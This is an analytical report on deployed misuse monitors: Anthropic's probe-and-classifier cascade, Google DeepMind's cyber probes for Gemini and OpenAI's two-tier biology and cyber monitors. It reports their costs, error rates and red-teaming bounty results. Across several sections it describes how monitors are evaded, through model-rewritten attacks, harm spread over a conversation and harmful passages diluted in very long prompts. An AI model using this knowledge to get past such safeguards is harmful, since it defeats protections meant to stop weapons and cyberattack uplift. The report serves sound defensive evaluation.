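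The first-generation output classifier dealt with the same problem by gradually shifting its training towards the highest score so far, or running maximum. Training on the running maximum alone can be difficult because only the highest-scoring token guides the learning at each point. In the researchers' tests, the softmax loss with smoothing let fewer attacks through than either the running maximum or the gradual version. Smoothing and softmax weighting each helped on their own, but worked best together.

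Even with averaging over 16 neighbouring tokens, a short passage full of technical terms can trigger a false alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in streaming probes that rely on the highest token score, where isolated keywords can trigger the probe. The proposed probe flags a text as harmful only if several segments support that classification. At a false positive rate of 1%, this improved recall by 35.55% over strong streaming probes. That rate would be low for the first stage of a cascade, though far too high for refusals.

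### Combining the probe with an external classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two external classifiers from their earlier cascade. They used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, and they set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test did not cover the very long prompts that Google DeepMind designed its Gemini probes to handle.

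How well a probe withstands direct attacks is less clear. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer much more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had raised the possibility that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. Testing on a fixed set of old attacks cannot determine whether probes are more or less robust.

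Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier gave the best results. A weighted average of their raw scores stopped clearly more attacks than either monitor alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped much less, probably because they ranked the attacks in a similar order and so tended to miss the same ones, while the probe's ranking differed more from theirs. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure success, which can exaggerate the benefit. The exaggeration is probably small, because equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones.

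The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both monitors in a cascade. The probe scores every exchange as the model generates the answer. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system calculates a final score:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In the cascade without a probe, the second stage made the final decision. Here, the final score after escalation is a weighted average of both stages, with slightly more than half of the weight on the probe. For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25. If the threshold were 0, the system would let the answer continue. A probe score of 4 with the same classifier score would give 0.85, and the system would stop the answer even though the classifier scored it as harmless.

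### What the probe saves

In production, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself costs almost nothing and the second stage is again a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, the cost per exchange is about

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

units, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is about 8 times less, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the reduction is about 40-fold. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so halving the share of escalated exchanges would now almost halve the total.

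In an offline test, a cascade of this kind was more robust than the Haiku-based classifier alone and used 100 times less computation. To save that much, it would have to escalate only about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalated 5.5%, which cuts computation about 18-fold compared with running the second stage on every exchange.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the earlier figures, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, although the older estimate was for a different model and slightly different classifiers. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computation than Opus 4.

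### The December 2025 shadow deployment

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the combined score flagged 0.05%, so the second check cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so some of those 50 exchanges may have been real attempts at misuse.

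Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows, with the computation for the previous generation set at 100:

| System | Relative computation for monitoring | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

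The 2026 paper's table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for the previous generation. The second generation's rate is 0.05%, a drop of about a third. Anthropic advertises a drop of 87%, but it calculates that figure from the 0.38% that the 2025 paper measured on a small sample.

The table also shows that the final system refused about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic probably considered this a good trade for an eightfold reduction in computation. The extra refusals could be false alarms, real attacks that the older cascade missed, or a result of different traffic, since the measurements cover different periods.

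Anthropic grants exemptions, after a manual review, to scientists who regularly trigger the classifiers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentions up to 10,000 exemptions at a large life sciences company and a few hundred other exempt users. A separate version of Claude for US government staff with security clearances does not require the classifiers.

### Red-teaming the four systems

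Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system and sent it about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. It must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions, because no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this system is the most robust of the four.

One finding is too few to support that conclusion. If findings are rare and independent, their number varies by chance according to a Poisson distribution. For an observed count of 1, the standard limits in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* mean that the expected count could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 5.57. For a count of 13, the range is 6.92 to 22.23. Dividing such limits by the number of queries gives a 95% interval for each system's rate of findings:

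| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 31.9 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.8 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system's true rate could be as high as 28 findings per million queries, well above the 18.7 measured for the previous generation. Comparing the two directly also does not establish that the final system is harder to break. It received 22% of their combined queries, so if both systems were equally easy to break, it would account for at most one of the 14 findings about 15% of the time.

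The evidence is somewhat better for exchange classifiers as a group. The three systems that use them had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, or about 8 per million, with an interval of roughly 3.5 to 16 that overlaps only partly with the previous generation's. The uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate because findings are not fully independent, since a skilled participant can find several vulnerabilities or adapt one attack into another.

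The bounties also differed in ways that could have changed the results. For the two-stage cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their grading criteria for practice, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped attackers. Anthropic also paid less than before for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. Participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, so they may have planned them less carefully, which would lower the number of findings per query even if the system were no harder to break.

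The time needed to find the vulnerability is not much more informative. Cunningham and colleagues note that each of the other systems had a vulnerability that was found in less than the 30 hours needed here. But the quickest of 13 findings will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally robust. Cunningham and colleagues report no red-teaming of the final system comparable to the experts' work on the earlier cascade, although they thank UK and US government testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions.

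Anthropic has continued to change its classifiers since then. The Anthropic risk report says that the company usually runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. Anthropic's standing bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and now pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its classifiers. Bounty participants and outside red-teamers had found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent one.

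These repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped, which weakens a safety case that relied on quick repairs. Anthropic has also scaled back the slower classifiers that reviewed past conversations for missed attacks, because it did not find their results useful enough to act on. It therefore depends more on the real-time classifiers and on outsiders to report attacks that get past them.

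## Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed its probes to detect a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks, and to handle much longer prompts than Anthropic used in its tests. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. A simple probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. A new design, trained without any long examples, missed 3% of them, but it missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Google now runs probes on Gemini that draw on this research, but it has published almost nothing about how they perform.

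### Why cyber misuse is hard to recognise

Attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A penetration tester, for example, attacks a client's systems with permission, but the prompt often doesn't show whether the user has permission. Attacks also involve a lot of ordinary programming, so a monitor has to distinguish harmful prompts from coding requests, which are even more common than legitimate security questions.

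The study's hard negatives are harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. They include a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, requests for Gemini to review code for weaknesses, and requests from students on security training platforms. The attacks include a request for instructions on a well-known way of breaking into databases, which a student could send word for word. Cybersecurity experts labelled both sets, but Kramár and colleagues suspect that some labels are wrong.

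Under Google's rules, what Gemini may answer depends on how concrete the help is. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) allows the model to analyse publicly known exploits and discuss defensive programming. The model may also answer general questions about offensive security if they name no specific target and the answers are easy to find online. The probes in the study read only the prompt, so they have to predict how concrete the answer will be.

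### Training on short prompts, testing on everything else

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe on activations from a single layer halfway through the model, whereas Anthropic's probe uses every layer. Activations from one layer are small enough to store on disk, which made it quick to try many designs. The training set was also small, with 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turned into attacks.

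The researchers deliberately made the tests differ from the training data, because real users will also send prompts unlike the training examples. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. Other tests used long conversations, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by a model.

The researchers made the longest prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, much as a programmer might paste in an entire codebase before asking a question about it. These prompts came close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000. The researchers had not trained any of the main probes on prompts like these.

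### How averaging hides a harmful passage

The simplest probe in the study, the mean linear probe, scores every token and takes the average:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, and xⱼ and w are the activations and learned weights, as in Anthropic's probe.

An attention probe can learn to give some tokens more weight than others. It first passes the activations at each token through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers yⱼ. It then calculates

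f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) (vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

The learned list vₕ determines a token's score, and qₕ determines how much that score counts. Each pair of lists is called a head. Different heads can respond to different signs of an attack, and the probe adds up their results.

MultiMax, one of the study's new designs, drops the averaging and keeps only the highest score for each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

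In a made-up example with one head, a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the result is above 0. The attention probe gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of a harmless one (exp(5) against exp(0)). The last row has a single harmless token that scores 8 by accident but gets no extra weight. The last column shows the design the researchers eventually selected, which averages over ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

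| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage and 100 other tokens | 4.5 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful passage and 999,900 other tokens | −1.0 | −0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| A million harmless tokens, one of which scores 8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 8 | −0.1 |

The first two rows contain the same harmful passage, but in the long prompt the mean score drops almost to that of harmless text. The attention probe does little better. Even if it gives each of the passage's 100 tokens 148 times the weight of any other token, they make up less than 2% of the total weight because there are almost a million others.

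The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, and the attention probe missed 87.88%. In the main results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

The same dilution appears in the method they propose for running an attention probe one token at a time. For each head, the probe keeps a running average A, which it updates at token t:

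Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

Here vₜ is the new token's score, and βₜ is its share of all the attention weight so far. The probe needs to store only two numbers per head, however long the text is. But if all tokens get equal weight, βₜ is 1/t, so the millionth token can move the average only a millionth of the way towards its own score.

### Taking the maximum over short windows

Taking the maximum solves the dilution problem but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by accident. If these errors are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one, and a million-token prompt has about a 63% chance. The researchers also set each probe's threshold using only short prompts, and a score that rarely appears in a short prompt may well appear in a long one.

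One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The version with 10 heads missed 0.4% of the attacks and flagged 7.76% of the harmless prompts, which is still far too many false alarms for people who work with large codebases.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. For each head, it calculates a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens:

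v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

f = maxₜ v̄ₜ

The probe calculates the attention weights αⱼ as before and again sums the results of its ten heads. A harmful passage gets the same score in a short prompt as in a long one, because only the ten tokens in the window count. One stray token with a high score usually isn't enough to give its window a high score, because its neighbours lower the average. But if the probe also gives that token most of the attention weight, the token dominates the average.

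The selected probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens for a similar reason.

### Long training examples and an automated search

As an alternative, the researchers trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the harmless long prompts, slightly better than the selected probe on both counts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit into the memory of Google's AI chips all at once and the software has to keep moving them in and out. This cost would recur with every new model.

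Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based probes on its own. Its best design missed 4.76% of the long attacks. This result is weaker evidence that training on short examples is enough, because the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep.

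Some of the search's early improvement came from lucky random starting values rather than better designs. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve their test attacks, some early ones crashed the servers, because the scoring system counted a missing reply as a success.

The results of ordinary probe training also depend partly on the random starting point. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. For a typical design, this reduced the overall error by about 0.3 percentage points compared with the median run. Choosing the best design instead of the mean linear probe reduced it by nearly 4 points.

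The new designs may offer little advantage on other tasks. When tested on an open Google model with tasks such as classifying news and judging moral statements, a plain attention probe did about as well as AlphaEvolve's designs. Those tests did not include the sudden change in length that makes averaging fail.

### What the error metric rewards

To compare monitors with a single number, the researchers combined their mistakes into a weighted error:

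E = (50 F₁ + 2 F₂ + 5 M) / 57

F₁ is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, F₂ is the average false positive rate on harmless security questions, and M is the average share of attacks missed. For the selected probe, this gives

(50 × 0.97% + 2 × 9.10% + 5 × 16.55%) / 57 ≈ 2.6%

With these weights, a change that wrongly flagged 0.5% fewer ordinary prompts would be worth making even if it missed 4% more attacks.

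The weights apply to error rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones, so the weights do not mean that Google considers one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm on ordinary traffic.

The researchers tolerate more false alarms on harmless security questions, so they gave these errors a low weight. That weight affected only the final comparison between monitors. The validation data used to set thresholds contained short ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions, so the thresholds balanced false alarms on ordinary prompts against missed attacks.

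The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes raised few false alarms but missed far too many attacks. The effect on the selected design was large:

| Test | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
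| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts more than tripled, to 0.7%, once it caught about half of the short attacks it had previously missed. That rate would be workable in the first stage of a cascade but too high for outright refusals. The test may overstate the problem for Gemini users in general, because coding prompts are probably harder to tell from attacks than most other traffic.

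### The selected probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash

For comparison, the researchers gave three Gemini models fixed instructions for recognising cyber misuse and asked each to classify the prompts. They also tried eight other sets of instructions, but none improved on the original for both false alarms and missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error of the three models, and its results differed from the selected probe's in revealing ways:

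| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
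| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe did better on harmless security questions, long attacks and known jailbreaks. Flash did better on ordinary traffic, and it missed about half as many attacks as the probe when a model had rewritten the request or when the harmful purpose emerged over a conversation. Only 41 of the probe's training examples were conversations of this kind, so training on more might help it catch them.

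Some of these differences are based on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 149 harmless security questions, of which the probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21. The figures for long attacks are consistent with 231 examples, of which the probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14.

Kramár and colleagues say their probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving is real, but whether the probes perform better depends on the weight given to missed attacks. With the original weight of 1, the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash. With a weight of 5, both language models had a lower weighted error than the probe. A fairer summary is that the probe makes different mistakes from Flash and costs almost nothing to run.

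The researchers resampled their 100 training runs to estimate how the probes would compare if each were trained and selected again. The selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time and the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's best design only 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. The researchers passed over another version of the selected probe with a slightly lower weighted error of 2.50% because its results varied much more.

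The error bars are wide. Flash had no training runs to vary, so its error bars show the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts. The probes' error bars leave that out and show only how much the result would vary with new random starting points, so they understate the true uncertainty.

### The rewritten attacks

The 42% miss rate is the most worrying result, because a determined attacker will not send requests in their plainest form. For this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack to make its purpose less obvious. Because rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, another automated check compared Gemini's answer with the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the other version's.

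The researchers call this test "adaptive red-teaming", but the final version gave the attacking model only one attempt and no feedback. An earlier version let the attacker learn from up to ten attempts. In a test on 100 requests, it did no better than repeating the first attempt independently, so they dropped the feedback. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

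Skilled people with weeks to work would probably find more than this system did, as they did against Anthropic's classifiers. Google DeepMind has not published a comparable bounty or human red-teaming exercise for these probes that reports the hours of effort and the number of universal jailbreaks found. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that doing so may be impossible.

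### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Because the probe and Flash make different mistakes, a cascade can be more accurate than either of them. Anthropic's cascade sends every exchange above a certain probe score to a second classifier. Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and uses the language model only for scores in between:

- If the score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes.
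- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt without a second check.

With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt scoring −4 would pass, one scoring 5 would count as an attack, and Flash would classify one scoring 0.5. The upper threshold saves computation on obvious attacks, but if a harmless prompt scores above it, nothing corrects the error.

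To find good thresholds, the researchers start by sending every case to the language model. They then sort the cases by probe score and reassign them to the probe from the top and bottom of the ranking, each time choosing the end that adds less error. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a case that the language model gets wrong. They continue until the probe handles every case, which gives them the lowest error at each level of cost.

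The best combination used the selected probe and sent about 8% of cases to Flash. Its weighted error was lower than that of either monitor alone. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. Flash also worked better in the cascade than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, which on its own missed nearly twice as many short attacks.

The exact saving is unclear. If the deferred prompts are of average length, sending 8% of all prompts to Flash costs about a twelfth as much as sending every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring only about 2% of prompts. The main text gives the deferred share as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The saving would be large in each case, and the exact figure matters mainly for planning computing capacity.

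The cascade's accuracy gain is also uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers used the test results to find the best setting, which tends to overstate its performance. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity. Many of the rewritten attacks may also get such a low probe score that they never reach Flash.

### What Google has put into production

Kramár and colleagues studied probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not test probes on the model's answers or check whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. They call probes on answers an important direction for future work.

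The paper says its findings informed the deployment of probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini" and credits a separate Google team, Gemini Introspection, with adding them. It does not identify the products or say whether the live probes use the selected design. It also does not give the live threshold, the flag rate or the response to a flag. The test results are therefore evidence of what this kind of probe can do, but the live system's error rates could be quite different.

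Google's safety reports for individual models add little. The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro says the model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on individual skills and none of 13 newer ones that required a complete attack. As a precaution, Google launched it with safeguards that may include "query filters" and other input filtering. The report does not mention probes. It says internal and external red teams continually test the safeguards against universal jailbreaks. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the next version had also reached the early-warning threshold but not the critical level, and safeguards remained active.

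By October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes only about one of its 217 pages to safeguards that operate while the model is in use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that these safeguards include "introspection probes", prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, text-matching rules and monitors that read the model's chain of thought. Kramár and colleagues credit a team with a matching name, so the probes are probably activation probes of the kind they studied. thezvi also notes that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Google separately looks for deliberate misuse after launch and takes action against accounts, but it is unclear whether the probes are used for this.

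Google also offers a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to vetted defenders and its own teams, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (October 1, 2026). This spares some security professionals, whose legitimate questions look most like attacks, from false alarms. Students and independent researchers who don't qualify still have to use the guarded version.

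Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced later in October for software engineering and cybersecurity, also has "real-time misuse defenses" that build on Argon's. Selected defenders get access first, and Google plans to use their feedback to refine the safeguards before a wider release. Google also announced results on finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, but it ran those tests without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). The scores therefore don't measure how often the monitors would interrupt the same work in ordinary use.

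## OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor, from o3 to GPT-5.5

Since July 2025, OpenAI has used a fast classifier to check whether a conversation is about biology, and then a slower reasoning monitor to judge whether the content is safe to show. The classifier checks only the subject, whereas the first-stage monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for signs of misuse. OpenAI added a similar pair for cybersecurity in February 2026. On tests designed to be difficult, the reasoning monitors caught between 78% and 89% of the content that OpenAI wanted them to catch. OpenAI has not published a recall figure for the two tiers together, and its safeguards report on GPT-5.5, the last model before OpenAI added probes, gives no recall figures for either tier.

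### The single monitor on o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 with a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical threats. OpenAI had determined that neither model reached the High threshold, so its framework did not yet require safeguards at that level.

Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations, and the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests, according to Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*. CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes the tests as simulated. If the monitor only judged saved conversations, the red-teamers could not rephrase a request after a block, and the 98.7% is weak evidence of how well the monitor stops persistent attackers.

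### How the system handles one conversation

The two-tier design arrived with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates software for the user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as its first High-capability system in biology. All of the agent's traffic goes through these steps:

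1. The topical classifier decides whether the text is about biology. If it isn't, the check ends there.
2. If it is, the reasoning monitor decides which category of OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy the text belongs to, if any.
3. If the category is above OpenAI's policy line, the system blocks the text.

The system checks the user's message, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer, so a single turn can involve several checks. The taxonomy has three main categories:

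- Biological weaponization is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology consists of general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

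OpenAI draws the line between the last two categories. A student who asks how vaccines work will trigger the topical classifier, but the reasoning monitor should classify the question as low-risk and let the answer through. A vaccine researcher who asks for a detailed procedure for modifying a virus should not get one, however good the reason. OpenAI planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted researchers detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking weaponization. Because the monitor returns a category, OpenAI can draw the line in a different place for different users without training a new monitor.

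OpenAI calls the second tier of the later cybersecurity version a "safety reasoner" and compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, its publicly released family of reasoning monitors.

OpenAI acknowledges that prohibited information could appear briefly on screen outside the final answer, for example in a summary of the agent's reasoning, before the system blocks that answer. It considers this information unlikely to be detailed enough to be dangerous.

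### Screening by topic or by signs of misuse

A small, fast model can tell whether a text is about biology, which is much easier than telling whether it is dangerous. The topical classifier also doesn't need retraining when OpenAI changes its mind about which biology is dangerous. It still flags a harmful request when an attacker invents an innocent purpose for it, as long as the request is recognisably about biology.

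The disadvantage is that the classifier also escalates homework questions. The amount of escalated traffic follows from the classifier's recall and precision:

escalated share = topic's share of traffic × recall / precision

OpenAI reports that its classifier has a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for biology, so it escalates about 1.3 exchanges for every one that is about biology. If 3% of a million exchanges were about biology, the classifier would escalate about 39,000 exchanges, nearly all of them harmless. Of these, 28,800 would be about biology and the rest would be false positives.

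Anthropic's probe, which looks for misuse, escalated 5.5% of traffic. Screening by topic therefore doesn't necessarily take more compute, depending on how common the topic is. Raising the threshold makes a misuse monitor escalate less, but a topical classifier with high recall has to escalate nearly all traffic on its topic. That could take a lot of compute for cybersecurity on a coding agent, because security comes up in a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI has not published the share of its traffic that concerns biology or cybersecurity. Each escalated case probably also takes more compute than in Anthropic's cascade, because OpenAI's second tier is a reasoning monitor.

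### The published error rates

OpenAI published error rates for the biology monitors in July 2025, and OpenAI published rates for the cybersecurity monitors with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026:

| Monitor | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology topical classifier | Prompts and answers resembling live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology reasoning monitor | Difficult prompts and answers | 83.8% | 64.7% |
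| Cybersecurity topical classifier | Prompts and answers resembling live traffic | over 90% | not published |
| Cybersecurity safety reasoner, on prompts | Difficult prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity safety reasoner, on answers | Difficult answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI largely chose the recall of its topical classifiers by setting their thresholds to catch at least 95% of biology content and at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It used synthetic labels, so these figures measure agreement with another automated system. They also cover all content on each topic, nearly all of which is harmless.

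The test sets for the reasoning monitors include successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Experts in each field labelled every example by hand and compared their judgements to keep them consistent.

Recall on a set like this is a poor estimate of recall on live traffic. Suppose an old monitor catches 990 out of 1,000 attacks, and the developer builds a test from the 10 it missed. A new monitor that catches 8 of those 10 and still catches the other 990 has a recall of 80% on the test but 99.8% on all 1,000 attacks. So the biology monitor's 83.8% isn't evidence that OpenAI's monitoring got worse after the 98.7% reported for o3 and o4-mini. Recall on live traffic could also be lower than 83.8%, because a real attacker may use a method that appears in neither test.

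The precision figures don't apply to live traffic either, and outsiders can't calculate the false positive rate from the table because OpenAI has not published the share of harmful examples in each test set. In the cybersecurity test, about three in four of the answers that the safety reasoner flagged were acceptable under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch more dangerous content. It lists the resulting false alarms among the remaining risks because they add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

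### Combining the two tiers

Both tiers have to flag a harmful text before the system blocks it. If their errors are independent, the combined recall for biology is the product of the two published figures:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

On this calculation, a single check would block about 80 out of 100 harmful texts.

The two monitors' errors may not be independent, so their combined recall could be anywhere from 79.8% to 83.8%. It would be 83.8% if the topical classifier missed only texts that the reasoning monitor would also have missed. If the two never missed the same text, their misses would add up to 20.2% and the combined recall would be 79.8%.

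A much larger uncertainty is whether the 96.0% applies to attacks at all. The classifier should almost never miss a plain request for help with a pathogen, because the request is so obviously about biology. It could do far worse on requests that disguise their subject, and the whole cascade can't catch a higher share of those requests than the classifier does.

The calculation also leaves out other layers of protection. The check on the answer may still catch a harmful request that the check on the prompt missed. The model is also trained to respond safely. Without the monitors, ChatGPT agent gave safe responses to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic.

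Even a monitor with perfect recall would not stop someone from assembling a plan out of many low-risk answers. OpenAI considers this risk low because people with no background in biology gained little from ChatGPT agent in a trial with two written quizzes on biological threats. However, the trial tested only for a large effect on scores, so it does not rule out a moderate benefit. Average scores on one quiz were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it.

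### GPT-5 and access for outside developers

GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the same biology monitors. OpenAI did not test them again, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the figures from July. The monitors covered all traffic to the model's reasoning versions.

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that lets other companies build products on a model. API access makes it harder to know whom to ban, because a dangerous request may come from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. OpenAI therefore asked developers to attach an identifier to each customer's requests. For flagged users, OpenAI may hold back an answer until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model generates the answer and interrupt it.

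Red-teaming of GPT-5 gave a more favourable picture of the biology monitor than the difficult test set had:

- Nineteen red-teamers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered only 3 of them practically useful for developing a weapon, and found that the monitor would have blocked all 3.
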